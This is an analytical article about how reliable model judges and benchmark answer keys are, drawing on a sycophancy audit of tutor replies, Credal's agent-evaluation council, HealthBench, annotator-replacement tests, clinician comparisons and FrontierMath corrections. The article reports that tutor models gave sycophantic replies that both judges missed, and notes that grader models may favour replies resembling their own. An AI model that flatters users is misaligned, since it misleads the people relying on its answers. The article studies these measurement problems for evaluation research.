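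People read 630 of the 4,529 replies. If 10.2% of the other 3,899 were sycophantic replies that both judges passed, that would add about 400 (interval roughly 220 to 690) to the 639 already counted. The sycophancy rate would then be about 23% (interval 19% to 29%). The published rate is one in seven, but the true rate could be closer to one in four. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that the disagreement rate understates the uncertainty, but they corrected only the ten replies they had caught, which changed the rate by 0.2 percentage points.

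The 23% could also be too high. The people who reread the agreed passes had designed the test, and the paper doesn't say whether they could see the judges' verdicts. Anyone who has just labelled hundreds of disputed replies as sycophantic may be too quick to see sycophancy in the next hundred. Having other people reread the passes without seeing the earlier verdicts would help rule this out.

Agreement between these two judges was a weak check. GPT-5.2 passed 97% of all replies, so its pass added little information to Claude's. Among its own replies, GPT-5.2 passed every one that Claude passed. At the rate found in the audit, reading 530 replies that both judges passed would have turned up about 54 missed failures.

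### How often agreeing judges are wrong

Judges with better-matched thresholds can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known preferences. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

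Correlated errors make agreed verdicts less reliable. If two judges were each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of pairs. An error correlation of 0.56 would add 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.1 percentage points, for a total of about 4.8%. The judges would then agree on 93.5% of pairs, and about one in 20 of those agreed verdicts would be wrong, compared with about one in 130 under independence. Reviewing every disagreement would catch none of these errors.

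Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Adding weaker open models made the panel's errors more varied but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote from 93.3%, with the three strong judges alone, to 91.5%.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and contradicted the human majority on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. But Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the human annotators, so the human majority may have been narrow on some of the 29.

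When model judges share a disagreement with the human label, the cause may also be an error in the label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built specifically for grading. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, and the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The possible causes listed in the study include shared training, conventions that the human raters never wrote down, and disagreement among the raters. Its data can't separate these explanations.

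The error rate among agreed cases can be much lower than in the tutor study. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of 1,507 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark, in which language models checked whether each task's materials were consistent. Experts settled the 107 disagreements. Reviewers then relabelled 90 of the 1,400 agreed tasks without seeing the earlier labels and changed two, both of which were false alarms. The estimated error rate, weighted for how the 90 were drawn, was 0.85%, or about 12 tasks. A software defect can either be triggered or not, which may leave less room for a shared misreading than a tutor's tone does.

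At the other end, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes a small search for cases that automatic detectors had missed. About 14% of the conversations, apparently 4 of 29, contained mistreatment, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. Because these rates differ so much, a team can't use another study's error rate and has to sample its own agreed cases.

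### Credal's rule for each question

Credal wanted to know whether its agents used their tools well. An agent session might include several tool calls, such as a search, a database lookup and a message to a colleague. People and a council of models separately labelled 450 sessions on four questions: whether the agent completed the task, how efficiently it worked, whether it used tools appropriately, and whether it got stuck in a loop. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini gave first opinions, and Anthropic's Opus, as chairman, issued the council's verdict.

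Credal had hoped to stop most of the human labelling if the two sides agreed. They agreed on about 60% of labels at the first check, and the article later gives an overall figure of 66.6%. The question about loops, on which everyone agreed, raises that overall figure. If the four questions count equally, agreement on the other three averaged about 55%, with 48% on tool use.

Credal sorted the disagreements into four causes:

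- In a severity shift, both sides see the same problem but differ on its degree, such as fully or partly completed.
- In a definition mismatch, people and the council interpret the rubric differently. Most disputes about tool use were of this kind.
- In a schema gap, one side has finer categories. The council separated "slightly over" from "wasteful", for example, while people treated them as one.
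- In a human error, the label turns out to be wrong on a careful second reading.

Three of these causes concern the criterion and one concerns the label. The list has no entry for a mistake by the council, although Credal also says that the council systematically called reasonable tool calls unnecessary. Anyone using this list would have to attribute a council mistake to some other cause, which could make the council look better than it was.

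People settled disputes in 61 sessions, and Credal wrote a rule for each question based on their decisions. Another model then applied the rules to 280 more sessions.

| Question | Rule for a disagreement | Credal's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The higher score stands | The council was too strict about partial completion |
| Tools used appropriately | The human's "appropriate" stands unless at least two calls were clearly redundant | The council flagged too many reasonable calls |
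| Efficiency | The council's label stands | The council examined each call, while people gave an overall impression |
| Looped | None needed | The two sides always agreed |

The rule for efficiency is plausible because a person reading a long session once can easily miss the fourth repetition of a search, while the council looks at every call. It would still be worth checking that the council's categories match what customers consider wasteful.

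Other studies have also found judges stricter than people on partly met criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges agreed with experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts said an answer violated a criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts said it met the criterion. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, the judge labeled 158 sampled fields fabricated, and the human annotator counted 44 of them as partial matches. These results make Credal's observation more believable, though being stricter than people is not always a mistake.

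But if the council is too strict about task completion, the natural remedy is to trust the human. Credal's rule takes the higher score, so it also raises the score when the council is more generous than the human, which the council's strictness doesn't justify. Suppose people mark 70 of 100 sessions as complete, the council marks 60, and both mark the same 50. The rule then counts 80 sessions as complete, more than either people or the council did. A company that grades its own agents should be especially careful with a rule that can only raise the score.

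The tool-use rule rests on fairly few cases. If disputes about tool use were spread evenly, only about 40 of them fell within the 61 sessions, so rare but serious problems may not have appeared there. An agent that sends one unnecessary email to a customer has made a single redundant call, so a human label of "appropriate" would stand, even though the email may do more harm than five repeated searches.

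Dividing authority by question also assumes that humans share a view on each question. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators and a judge graded 100 pairs of outputs. Overall, the annotators agreed with the judge about as well as with each other (kappas of 0.60 to 0.70 with the judge and 0.62 with each other). Agreement with the judge was lowest on some questions of style, where the annotators also disagreed among themselves. If the human always wins on such questions, the final label depends on which person graded the case.

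### What the rise from 48% to 95% measures

After adjudication, Credal compared the combined labels with the original human labels and found that agreement on tool use had risen from 48% to 95%. No independent group has checked this account.

The combined label equals the human label wherever the two sides already agreed, which was 48% of sessions. In the other 52%, it equals the human label only if the adjudicator chose the human side. The new agreement rate is 48% plus 52% times the share of disputes that the human side won. For that rate to be 95%, the human side must have won about 90% of the disputes.

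| Who wins disputes about tool use | Agreement with human labels afterwards |
|---|---|
| The council, always | 48% |
| A coin flip | 74% |
| Credal's adjudicators | 95% |
| The human, always | 100% |

Credal told the adjudicating model to favour the human label on this question, so the 95% shows that the model followed the rule. It would have been just as high if the human labels had been poor. Credal also counted how often the model chose each side on each question, but that too measures whether the model followed the rules. On efficiency, where the council wins, agreement with people barely rose, and Credal says that those labels became more defensible without becoming more like the human ones. That may well be true, but agreement with the original human labels can't show whether labels have improved on either question.

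Medical statisticians call this problem discrepant resolution. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against using results revised this way to estimate a test's performance. In its worked example, a new test and an imperfect older test agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A reliable third test, run on the nine disputed patients, matches the new test on eight. Changing the older test's results to match the third test's raises agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on seven of the patients they agreed on, so the new test was actually right on 96.4%. Revising results this way can never lower agreement, because only the disputed cases are rechecked.

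The FDA's remedy is to apply a trustworthy reference to the disputed cases and at least some of the agreed ones. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits a similar design to Meier in 1998 and proposes a way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from it. Credal could draw 50 disputed and 50 agreed sessions that were not used to write the rules, and ask people who had not labelled any of them to grade them blind. If the combined labels matched these new verdicts better than the original human labels did, Credal would have evidence of an improvement.

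### Cost, consistency and accountability

In the tutor study, people read 630 of 4,529 replies, or 14%. At the six or seven minutes per item implied by the earlier estimate for student-program feedback, this would take each reader about 70 hours, compared with nearly 500 hours for the whole set. At Credal, people labelled all 450 sessions before anyone adjudicated a dispute, so its rules saved human work only on the 280 later adjudications.

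The rules also don't let Credal drop the human labels, because "the human's label stands" can't settle a new session that no human has labelled. To apply what it learned from the human labels to new sessions, Credal would have to add it to the council's instructions, for example by telling the council to accept a single redundant call, and then test the council again. Credal instead plans to train a smaller model on the combined labels to predict the quality of tool calls. That model could work without people, but it would also learn any mistakes in the rules.

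A written rule is more consistent over time than case-by-case review, provided that the model applies it correctly. Kasneci and Kasneci discussed each case until they agreed, but they don't report reading any case a second time, so it is unclear how stable their labels are. However, case-by-case review lets a person notice something new, such as a tutor that avoids the question in a way the rubric doesn't cover.

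In the tutor study, a person is accountable for each human label, and the logs record whether people or the judges gave the final verdict. Kasneci and Kasneci published those logs, so other researchers can recompute the sycophancy rate under a different rule. Credal's rules are easier to dispute in general, since anyone can ask why two redundant calls matter and one doesn't. But a model made the final decision in most of Credal's disputed sessions, and a customer who challenged one of those decisions might find that no person had reviewed the dispute.

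The two rules also leave different errors behind. Human override fixed the disputes in the tutor study but left an estimated 400 bad replies among the agreed passes, which a random sample was enough to reveal. Credal's rules also leave agreed labels unchecked, and a wrong rule gives the wrong label in every dispute it covers. Once someone finds such an error, changing the rule corrects all the affected labels at once, but the error is harder to notice because the agreement rate will look excellent.

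## HealthBench: doctors write the criteria and a model gives the grades

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how well language models handle conversations about health. Physicians write the criteria for a good reply, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether each reply meets them. People read at least some of the disputed cases in the tutor study and at Credal, but the HealthBench physicians finish their work before anyone runs the test and cannot change the score if they disagree with GPT-4.1's verdict.

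According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped OpenAI create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 distinct criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

### One reply and its points

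Inspect Evals' documentation for an open-source version of HealthBench works through an example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin. She is scared of needles, worries about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. The reply explains why doctors prescribe insulin, lists the symptoms of low blood sugar, mentions that modern insulin pens have very fine needles, and tells her to follow her doctor's instructions on doses.

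| Criterion | Points | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | +5 | Met |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 | Met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | Met |
| Recommends asking a doctor about doses | +4 | Met |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | Not met |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 | Not met |

The score is the points earned divided by all the positive points available, here 22 / 22 = 1. A physician might object that a remark about fine needles does little for someone who is afraid of needles, and withhold the six points for it, which would lower the score to 16 / 22, or 0.73. If the grader also wrongly decided that the reply had invented something, the score would drop to 8 / 22, or 0.36. One mistaken verdict can therefore change a single reply's score a great deal, although mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out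 over 5,000 conversations.

Each call to the grader model includes the whole conversation but only one criterion, so grading a reply takes about ten calls. A reply can score below zero if its penalties exceed its points. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The physicians' choice of criteria also affects who scores well. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, while 8% concern the quality of communication. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13, compared with 0.49 for OpenAI's models of April 2025. As The Decoder notes, doctors don't usually answer patients in long chat messages, and a short, sensible reply loses many points for completeness, so the gap doesn't show that the physicians gave worse medical advice.

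### How physicians checked the grader

Physicians also graded replies themselves on 34 of the criteria, which OpenAI selected because physicians agreed strongly about them. This produced 60,896 examples, each with a conversation, a reply, a criterion and the majority verdict of several physicians. Anyone can test a different grader on the same examples.

HealthBench measures agreement with macro F1. F1 for the verdict "met" is twice the number of cases in which the grader and the physicians both said "met", divided by the number of times the grader said it plus the number of times the physicians said it. Macro F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for "not met". In the earlier example of 200 labelled cases, F1 is 2 × 140 / (160 + 150) = 0.90 for passes and 2 × 30 / (40 + 50) = 0.67 for failures, so macro F1 is 0.78. A grader that passed every case would get only 0.43, because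 its F1 for failures would be zero.

The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the model can grade the 34 criteria, but only indirect evidence for the other 48,500 or so. Criteria on which physicians agree are probably easier for a model too, so the result may overstate how well it grades the rest. But many of the remaining criteria require a specific fact, such as a dose, and a model can easily check whether a reply mentions one.

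The choice of grader can also change the results. The maintainers of Inspect Evals reran the test with a cheaper grader, GPT-4o mini. On all 5,000 conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.32, the same as in OpenAI's paper, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.16 to 0.22, so the gap between them shrank from 0.16 to 0.10. On the subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 0.02 to about 0.21. The rerun used only 250 of those conversations, which may explain part of the jump, but the standard error was less than 0.02.

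Letting physicians overrule individual verdicts would not solve this problem, because if one laboratory's physicians corrected its scores, nobody could compare them with other laboratories' scores. A public benchmark needs the same grader for everyone, even an imperfect one. When physicians find a mistake, the benchmark's owner has to amend the criterion or the grader and rerun every model.

### What changed in HealthBench Professional

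Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' work, such as choosing a treatment, writing notes and searching for evidence. It doesn't use Calderon and colleagues' formal test, described below, but physicians did much more to check the standard than they did for HealthBench.

OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review written for clinicians, describes the procedure. A physician holds a conversation with a model, writes the rubric and rates the reply from 1 to 7. Another physician independently reviews the case and its rubric, and a final review settles anything unclear. OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidate tasks, deliberately including a high share of difficult ones. In about a third of the tasks, the physician was trying to make the model fail. The physician's rating helps sort cases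 by difficulty, but a model assigns the score by applying the rubric.

OpenAI also added a length penalty. A reply loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character reply loses about 5.9 points. When OpenAI set GPT-5.4 to write more, its replies grew by about 1,300 characters and scored 3.9 points higher before the penalty. The penalty for 1,300 extra characters is 3.8 points, which cancels almost all of the gain.

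The new grader is GPT-5.4, set to low reasoning effort. It is more capable than GPT-4.1, but its grades aren't necessarily closer to doctors' judgement, and the earlier comparison with physicians doesn't apply to it. GPT-5.4 also powers the best-scoring system, ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the grader may favour replies that resemble its own.

The published scores give some idea of how much a grader's preference for its own style could matter. On writing and documentation, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 64.1, GPT-5.4 on its own scored 34.6, and specialist physicians scored 32.1. Any such preference can't explain most of ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead over the physicians, because GPT-5.4 should have benefited too. On questions about patient care, both versions scored about 51 and the physicians 42.7. A modest preference could account for much of that smaller gap.

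### A formal test for replacing an annotator

OpenAI's comparison treats a grader as good enough if it agrees with physicians about as well as another physician would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. The test requires at least three annotators (people who label cases) and a random sample of cases, usually 50 to 100, that they have all labelled.

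1. The team leaves out one annotator. For each case, it works out what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and what share agree with the person left out.
2. It calculates how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. It subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's figure because human labels cost more. The model beats the person if its own figure is significantly higher than what remains.
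4. It repeats this for every annotator. If the model beats at least half of them, it passes.

In symbols, the model beats annotator j if the data allow the team to reject the hypothesis

ρ(model, j) ≤ ρ(human, j) − ε

where the two ρ values are the figures from the second step. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They also tighten the threshold for significance, because the team runs one test per annotator. With three annotators, the model can claim two wins only if the second-smallest p-value is at most about 0.018.

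Suppose three doctors pass or fail 100 replies. They all agree on 75. Doctor A dissents alone on 4 replies, Doctor B on 9 and Doctor C on 12. The model's grade differs from the doctors' on 16 of the 75 unanimous replies. When the doctors split, the model's grade matches the majority's on 2 of the 4 replies where A dissents, 7 of the 9 where B does and 10 of the 12 where C does.

When the team leaves out B, the model does better on the 7 replies where it matched A and C but B didn't. B does better on the 16 replies where all the doctors agreed and the model didn't. The other 77 are ties, either because B and the model gave the same verdict or because A and C disagreed. The model does at least as well as B on 84% of the replies, and B does at least as well as the model on 93%, so B leads by 9 percentage points. The team then tests whether this lead is significantly smaller than the 20 points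 that ε allows.

| Doctor left out | Model does better | Doctor does better | Tie | Doctor's lead | p-value | Model wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 16 | 82 | 14 points | 0.070 | No |
| B | 7 | 16 | 77 | 9 points | 0.011 | Yes |
| C | 10 | 16 | 74 | 6 points | 0.004 | Yes |

The model beats two of the three doctors and passes, but only because of the allowance. With an ε of 0.1, it would beat none of them. Each doctor agreed with the other two more often than the model did, and the model disagreed with all three on more than a fifth of the replies that they graded the same way.

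The suggested values of ε are highest for experts because their labels cost the most. But wrong verdicts often do the most harm in expert work too. Calderon and colleagues accept any ε that researchers can justify, and they name the harm from mistakes as one possible reason. For a medical grader, that harm would often justify a value well below 0.2.

### How often models pass

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. Including four examples in the prompt usually improved results, but asking the model to reason step by step often made them worse. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, so we can't infer much about current models from their pass rates.

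Results also varied within a dataset. Every model passed on questions about the colour of skin lesions but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies to queer teenagers seeking support, every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the other nine qualities. A team that tests only the overall score could miss such differences and rely on the model for a criterion it grades badly.

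The test can be too easy when most cases have the same label. In the SummEval news summaries, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. A model that always gave the top score would tie on nearly all cases and pass without judging any summaries. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to cases with rare labels.

The requirement that the same people label every case also rules out many datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one randomly chosen human label per case with the model's and measures how much agreement within the group falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most a tenth. If Krippendorff's alpha among three people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44. Agreement with the model included must therefore stay above 0.56, with enough data to rule out chance.

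Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which the earlier test could not handle. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. With the best of several prompts for each model, they passed in 95, or 47%, so replacement still failed more often than it succeeded. The 47% figure may be somewhat optimistic if the same cases were used both to choose the prompt and to test it.

### Matching the group is not the same as being right

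Both tests measure whether a model agrees with a group of people, and the group may be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge in their test always gives the majority verdict. If all three doctors overlook a dangerous drug interaction and the model catches it, the model loses that case to every doctor. A model that also missed the interaction would do better on the test and be more dangerous to rely on.

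Omar and colleagues have a reasonable reply for tasks with no independent answer. If human judgement defines which of two responses is more helpful, a grader should be measured by its agreement with people. Some medical criteria, such as tact, may also be matters of judgement, but others are factual, such as whether two drugs interact. For factual criteria, a team should check disputed cases against a guideline or another reliable source before counting them against the model.

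Poor annotators can also make a model look good. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could recruit them on purpose, and ask researchers to publish the annotators' qualifications and how well the annotators agreed. A model can also pass Omar and colleagues' test while disagreeing with a minority of annotators, such as the people most often targeted by hate speech. They therefore suggest running the test separately for each group whose views matter.

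### RAND: better than some nonexperts

Calderon and colleagues also describe a version for teams with only one trusted expert. The team treats the expert's labels as correct and checks whether the model matches them more closely than a nonexpert does. Dev and colleagues asked a similar question in the RAND study, using a different statistical method. Besides school essays, they used answers to specialist biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. All four sets had human grades that the researchers treated as expert judgements.

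They compared five ways of using a model to grade. The simplest gives it the whole rubric in one prompt. The others have a model rewrite the rubric, grade one item at a time, break the rubric into weighted criteria, or tune the prompt automatically on artificial examples. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale.

| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
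|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| One item at a time | – | 14.4% | 8.6% | – |
| Weighted criteria | 13.6% | – | – | 23.5% |
| Tuned prompt | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |

The single rubric was best or close to best everywhere, while two of the more elaborate methods failed badly on harmful requests. Dev and colleagues suspect that rewritten rubrics add noise and that the tuned prompts fit the artificial examples too closely. They also report that a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but only relative to weaker graders, including an older model built for evaluation.

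HealthBench's grader judges one criterion at a time. In the RAND study, this method helped some smaller models, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 did not improve, so a strong grader might be able to grade a whole HealthBench rubric in one call, which would cost less. Separate verdicts still make it easier for a physician to find the criterion that caused a surprising score.

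The comparison with people is much weaker evidence. GPT-4.1's small lead over the administrative assistants on the essays was statistically significant. On the biology answers, it was compared with three research assistants who had taken at most an introductory college course. In the simplest analysis, its error was 5.3 points lower than theirs. Allowing for differences between individual graders reduced the gap to 1.5 points, which was no longer statistically significant. With three people per task, one unusually careful or careless assistant can change the result.

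### Rwanda: where local clinicians disagreed with the models

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared models with clinicians who know the setting. Rwandan community health workers had written questions of the kind they might ask when they need clinical advice. The researchers used 524 of these, each with answers from several AI models and a local clinician, for a total of about 3,000 answers.

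Six general practitioners from a district hospital scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. They worked in two groups of three. In each group, two members graded independently and then discussed any scores more than one point apart. The third supervised. Five models graded the same answers. A model counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

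Of the individual models, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with scores equivalent to the clinicians' on 4 of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, a medical model, had equivalent scores on 3. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on 8 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on 8. The best weighted combination of models had equivalent scores on 5, so averaging harsh and lenient graders helped only a little.

No model was equivalent to the clinicians in grading demographic bias, which covers unfair treatment by age, sex, ethnicity or income. The models gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some of them. Combining models could not help, because they all missed the same problems.

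The models also agreed with each other more than with the clinicians. Average kappa was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. The clinicians' discussions probably raised their agreement, so the comparison somewhat favors them. Williams and colleagues did not record how scores changed during discussion, so the size of this effect is unknown.

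The clinicians favored answers written by people, which had 2.65 times the odds of a higher score from them. This could be bias, but the local clinicians may also have written answers that suited Rwandan clinics better. Claude's weakness was a stronger preference for longer answers. Each standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 2.57 with Claude, compared with 1.20 with the clinicians.

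Williams and colleagues contrast their result with HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. The rubrics may explain much of the difference. HealthBench graders answer yes or no to each criterion, which might be whether a reply names a medicine and its dose. Graders using the Rwandan rubric scored broad qualities, such as logical reasoning, from 1 to 5. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, also found that the judges agree more closely with clinicians when the criteria describe things a grader can observe.

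But the studies also used different models, clinicians and definitions of a match, so comparing them doesn't show how much the rubric mattered. The Rwandan prompt contained four examples but no national treatment guidelines, and Williams and colleagues think a more detailed prompt might narrow the gap. Local clinicians could also turn their concerns about bias into specific criteria, as HealthBench's physicians did for other problems. They would first have to notice the bias in real answers, which the models could not do.

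### Which person the model replaces

In HealthBench, a model replaces physicians as graders, but physicians still write the criteria. A hospital that adopted the same arrangement would still need physicians to write criteria for its own cases and to grade enough replies to check the model. The RAND study supports a narrower change, because grading essays better than an administrative assistant does not show that a model can replace a biologist. A model could take over from nonexpert graders, but experts would still provide the grades that show whether it is accurate.

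In Rwanda, the model would replace a local practitioner, and the evidence is against having it do all the grading. The clinicians received about $9.17 per answer, while Claude, the most expensive model, cost about 12 cents. A team could let Claude grade the four criteria on which it matched the clinicians and leave the other seven to people, but this would save far less than the difference in price suggests, because the clinicians would still have to read every answer.

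## FrontierMath and SWE-bench: expert answers found to be wrong

The HealthBench and Rwanda studies measured models against doctors' verdicts. The answer keys for mathematics and programming tests are also human labels, though they seem firmer because experts set them before any model takes the test. In 2026, two organisations rechecked such labels and found far more faults than they expected. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, corrected or removed 42% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI audited two versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software, and stopped recommending both.

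### How FrontierMath grades an answer

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems. The first version has 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Tiers 1–3 contain 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains 50 research-level problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch has published only 12 of the 350.

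A model can reason and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often an integer. Code checks the answer and awards one point or none, and nobody reads the model's reasoning. This grader would look almost perfect if calibrated against the answer key, because it only checks whether answers match the key.

A correct answer can be marked wrong if the problem statement, the key or the checking code is faulty. Epoch found two such cases in Tier 4 in January 2026. In one, the checking code was wrong, so Epoch could regrade its stored answers, and five model configurations gained a point. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the models had answered a different question. Epoch had to run the problem again with every model that had scored above 10%, and two solved it. A public example problem also had a misprint, and several models had correctly answered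 the question as printed.

### From 7% to 42%

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) repeats that estimate, reports known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and assumes a 10% error rate to be conservative.

On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but it held back revised scores until people had finished a thorough review. The corrected version followed on 12 June. These are the changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), with the totals worked out:

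| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 128 (42.7%) | 19 (38%) | 147 (42%) |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The first estimate was therefore too low by a factor of six. Epoch hasn't explained why. One plausible reason is that a reviewer who reads an author's solution tends to follow its reasoning, including any mistakes, while a model that attempts the problem from scratch may reach a different answer.

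### The model may challenge, but only a person may change

Under Epoch's arrangement, a model could challenge an answer, but the answer changed only after people had reviewed it. This suits mathematics well because a challenge can point to a specific line in the solution, which a mathematician can check without trusting the model. A false alarm wastes some of the mathematician's time. If models could change the answer key themselves, a false alarm would add a new wrong answer to the benchmark, and models that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

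Checking the roughly 117 flagged problems would take about 470 hours of expert time if a mathematician spent four hours on each. Four hours is a guess, but it is consistent with problems that take hours or days to solve.

Epoch's published counts don't include the flags that people rejected, so "most are valid" remains Epoch's impression from before the review was finished. They also don't include an estimate of the errors that the review missed. The flags reported in May covered a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, but Epoch ended up changing 147, so at least 30 of the changed problems weren't among those flagged in May. Those changes may have come from later AI checks or from mathematicians who found other faults. The remaining 203 problems may be sound, but Epoch hasn't published a fresh human check of a random sample of them.

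### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 problems and the answer key is wrong for 10% of them. A perfect system answers all 1,000 correctly but scores 90%, because 100 of its answers don't match the key. Every answer the grader marks wrong is correct. For weaker systems, the scoring error is smaller and harder to see. The table assumes that the wrong keys are spread evenly and that no system matches a wrong key by chance, which is reasonable when most answers are large integers or complicated expressions.

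| True accuracy | Score | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 730 | 30 (4%) |
| 60% | 54% | 460 | 60 (13%) |
| 90% | 81% | 190 | 90 (47%) |
| 100% | 90% | 100 | 100 (100%) |

For a model that solves 30% of the problems, only about one in 24 of the answers marked wrong is correct. The model also failed the problems with the other 70 wrong keys, so those errors are easy to miss, and someone who rereads the failures may conclude that the test is sound. Once models solve 90% of the problems, almost half of the answers marked wrong are correct. People therefore tend to notice errors that were there from the start only when models become strong.

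In FrontierMath, 172 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 needed no change. If every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored about 57% on those tiers and 62% on Tier 4. Epoch describes the errors as small but critical, so these maximum scores are probably about right, though some faulty problems may still have accepted a correct answer. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 in the uncorrected version. The 50% may have been close to the highest score a system could get by solving the problems correctly.

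The ceiling also affects Epoch's forecast from October 2025. By then, models had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch guessed that more runs of the same models would never raise this to 70%, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that the models probably couldn't solve about 20% of the problems. But about 43% of the problems turned out to be faulty. Either nearly all the unsolved problems were faulty, or models had matched the stored answer on some faulty problems anyway. Epoch hasn't published which problems had errors, so outsiders can't tell how many of the unsolved problems were faulty. In either case, the 20% isn't a reliable measure of what models couldn't do.

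Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. This would be expected from the table above, since a 10% error rate shrinks the gap between a 60% model and a 90% model from 30 points to 27 but doesn't reverse their order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The difference between those scores and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% and 38% reflects both better models and corrections to the test. The errors did little harm to people who used FrontierMath only to compare models, but they badly misled those who used it to judge how much mathematics AI could do.

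### SWE-bench Verified: three reviewers per task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that users reported, and programmers later fixed, in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. Its solution passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the original fix and breaks nothing that worked before. These tests serve as the answer key, although programmers wrote them only to check one particular fix.

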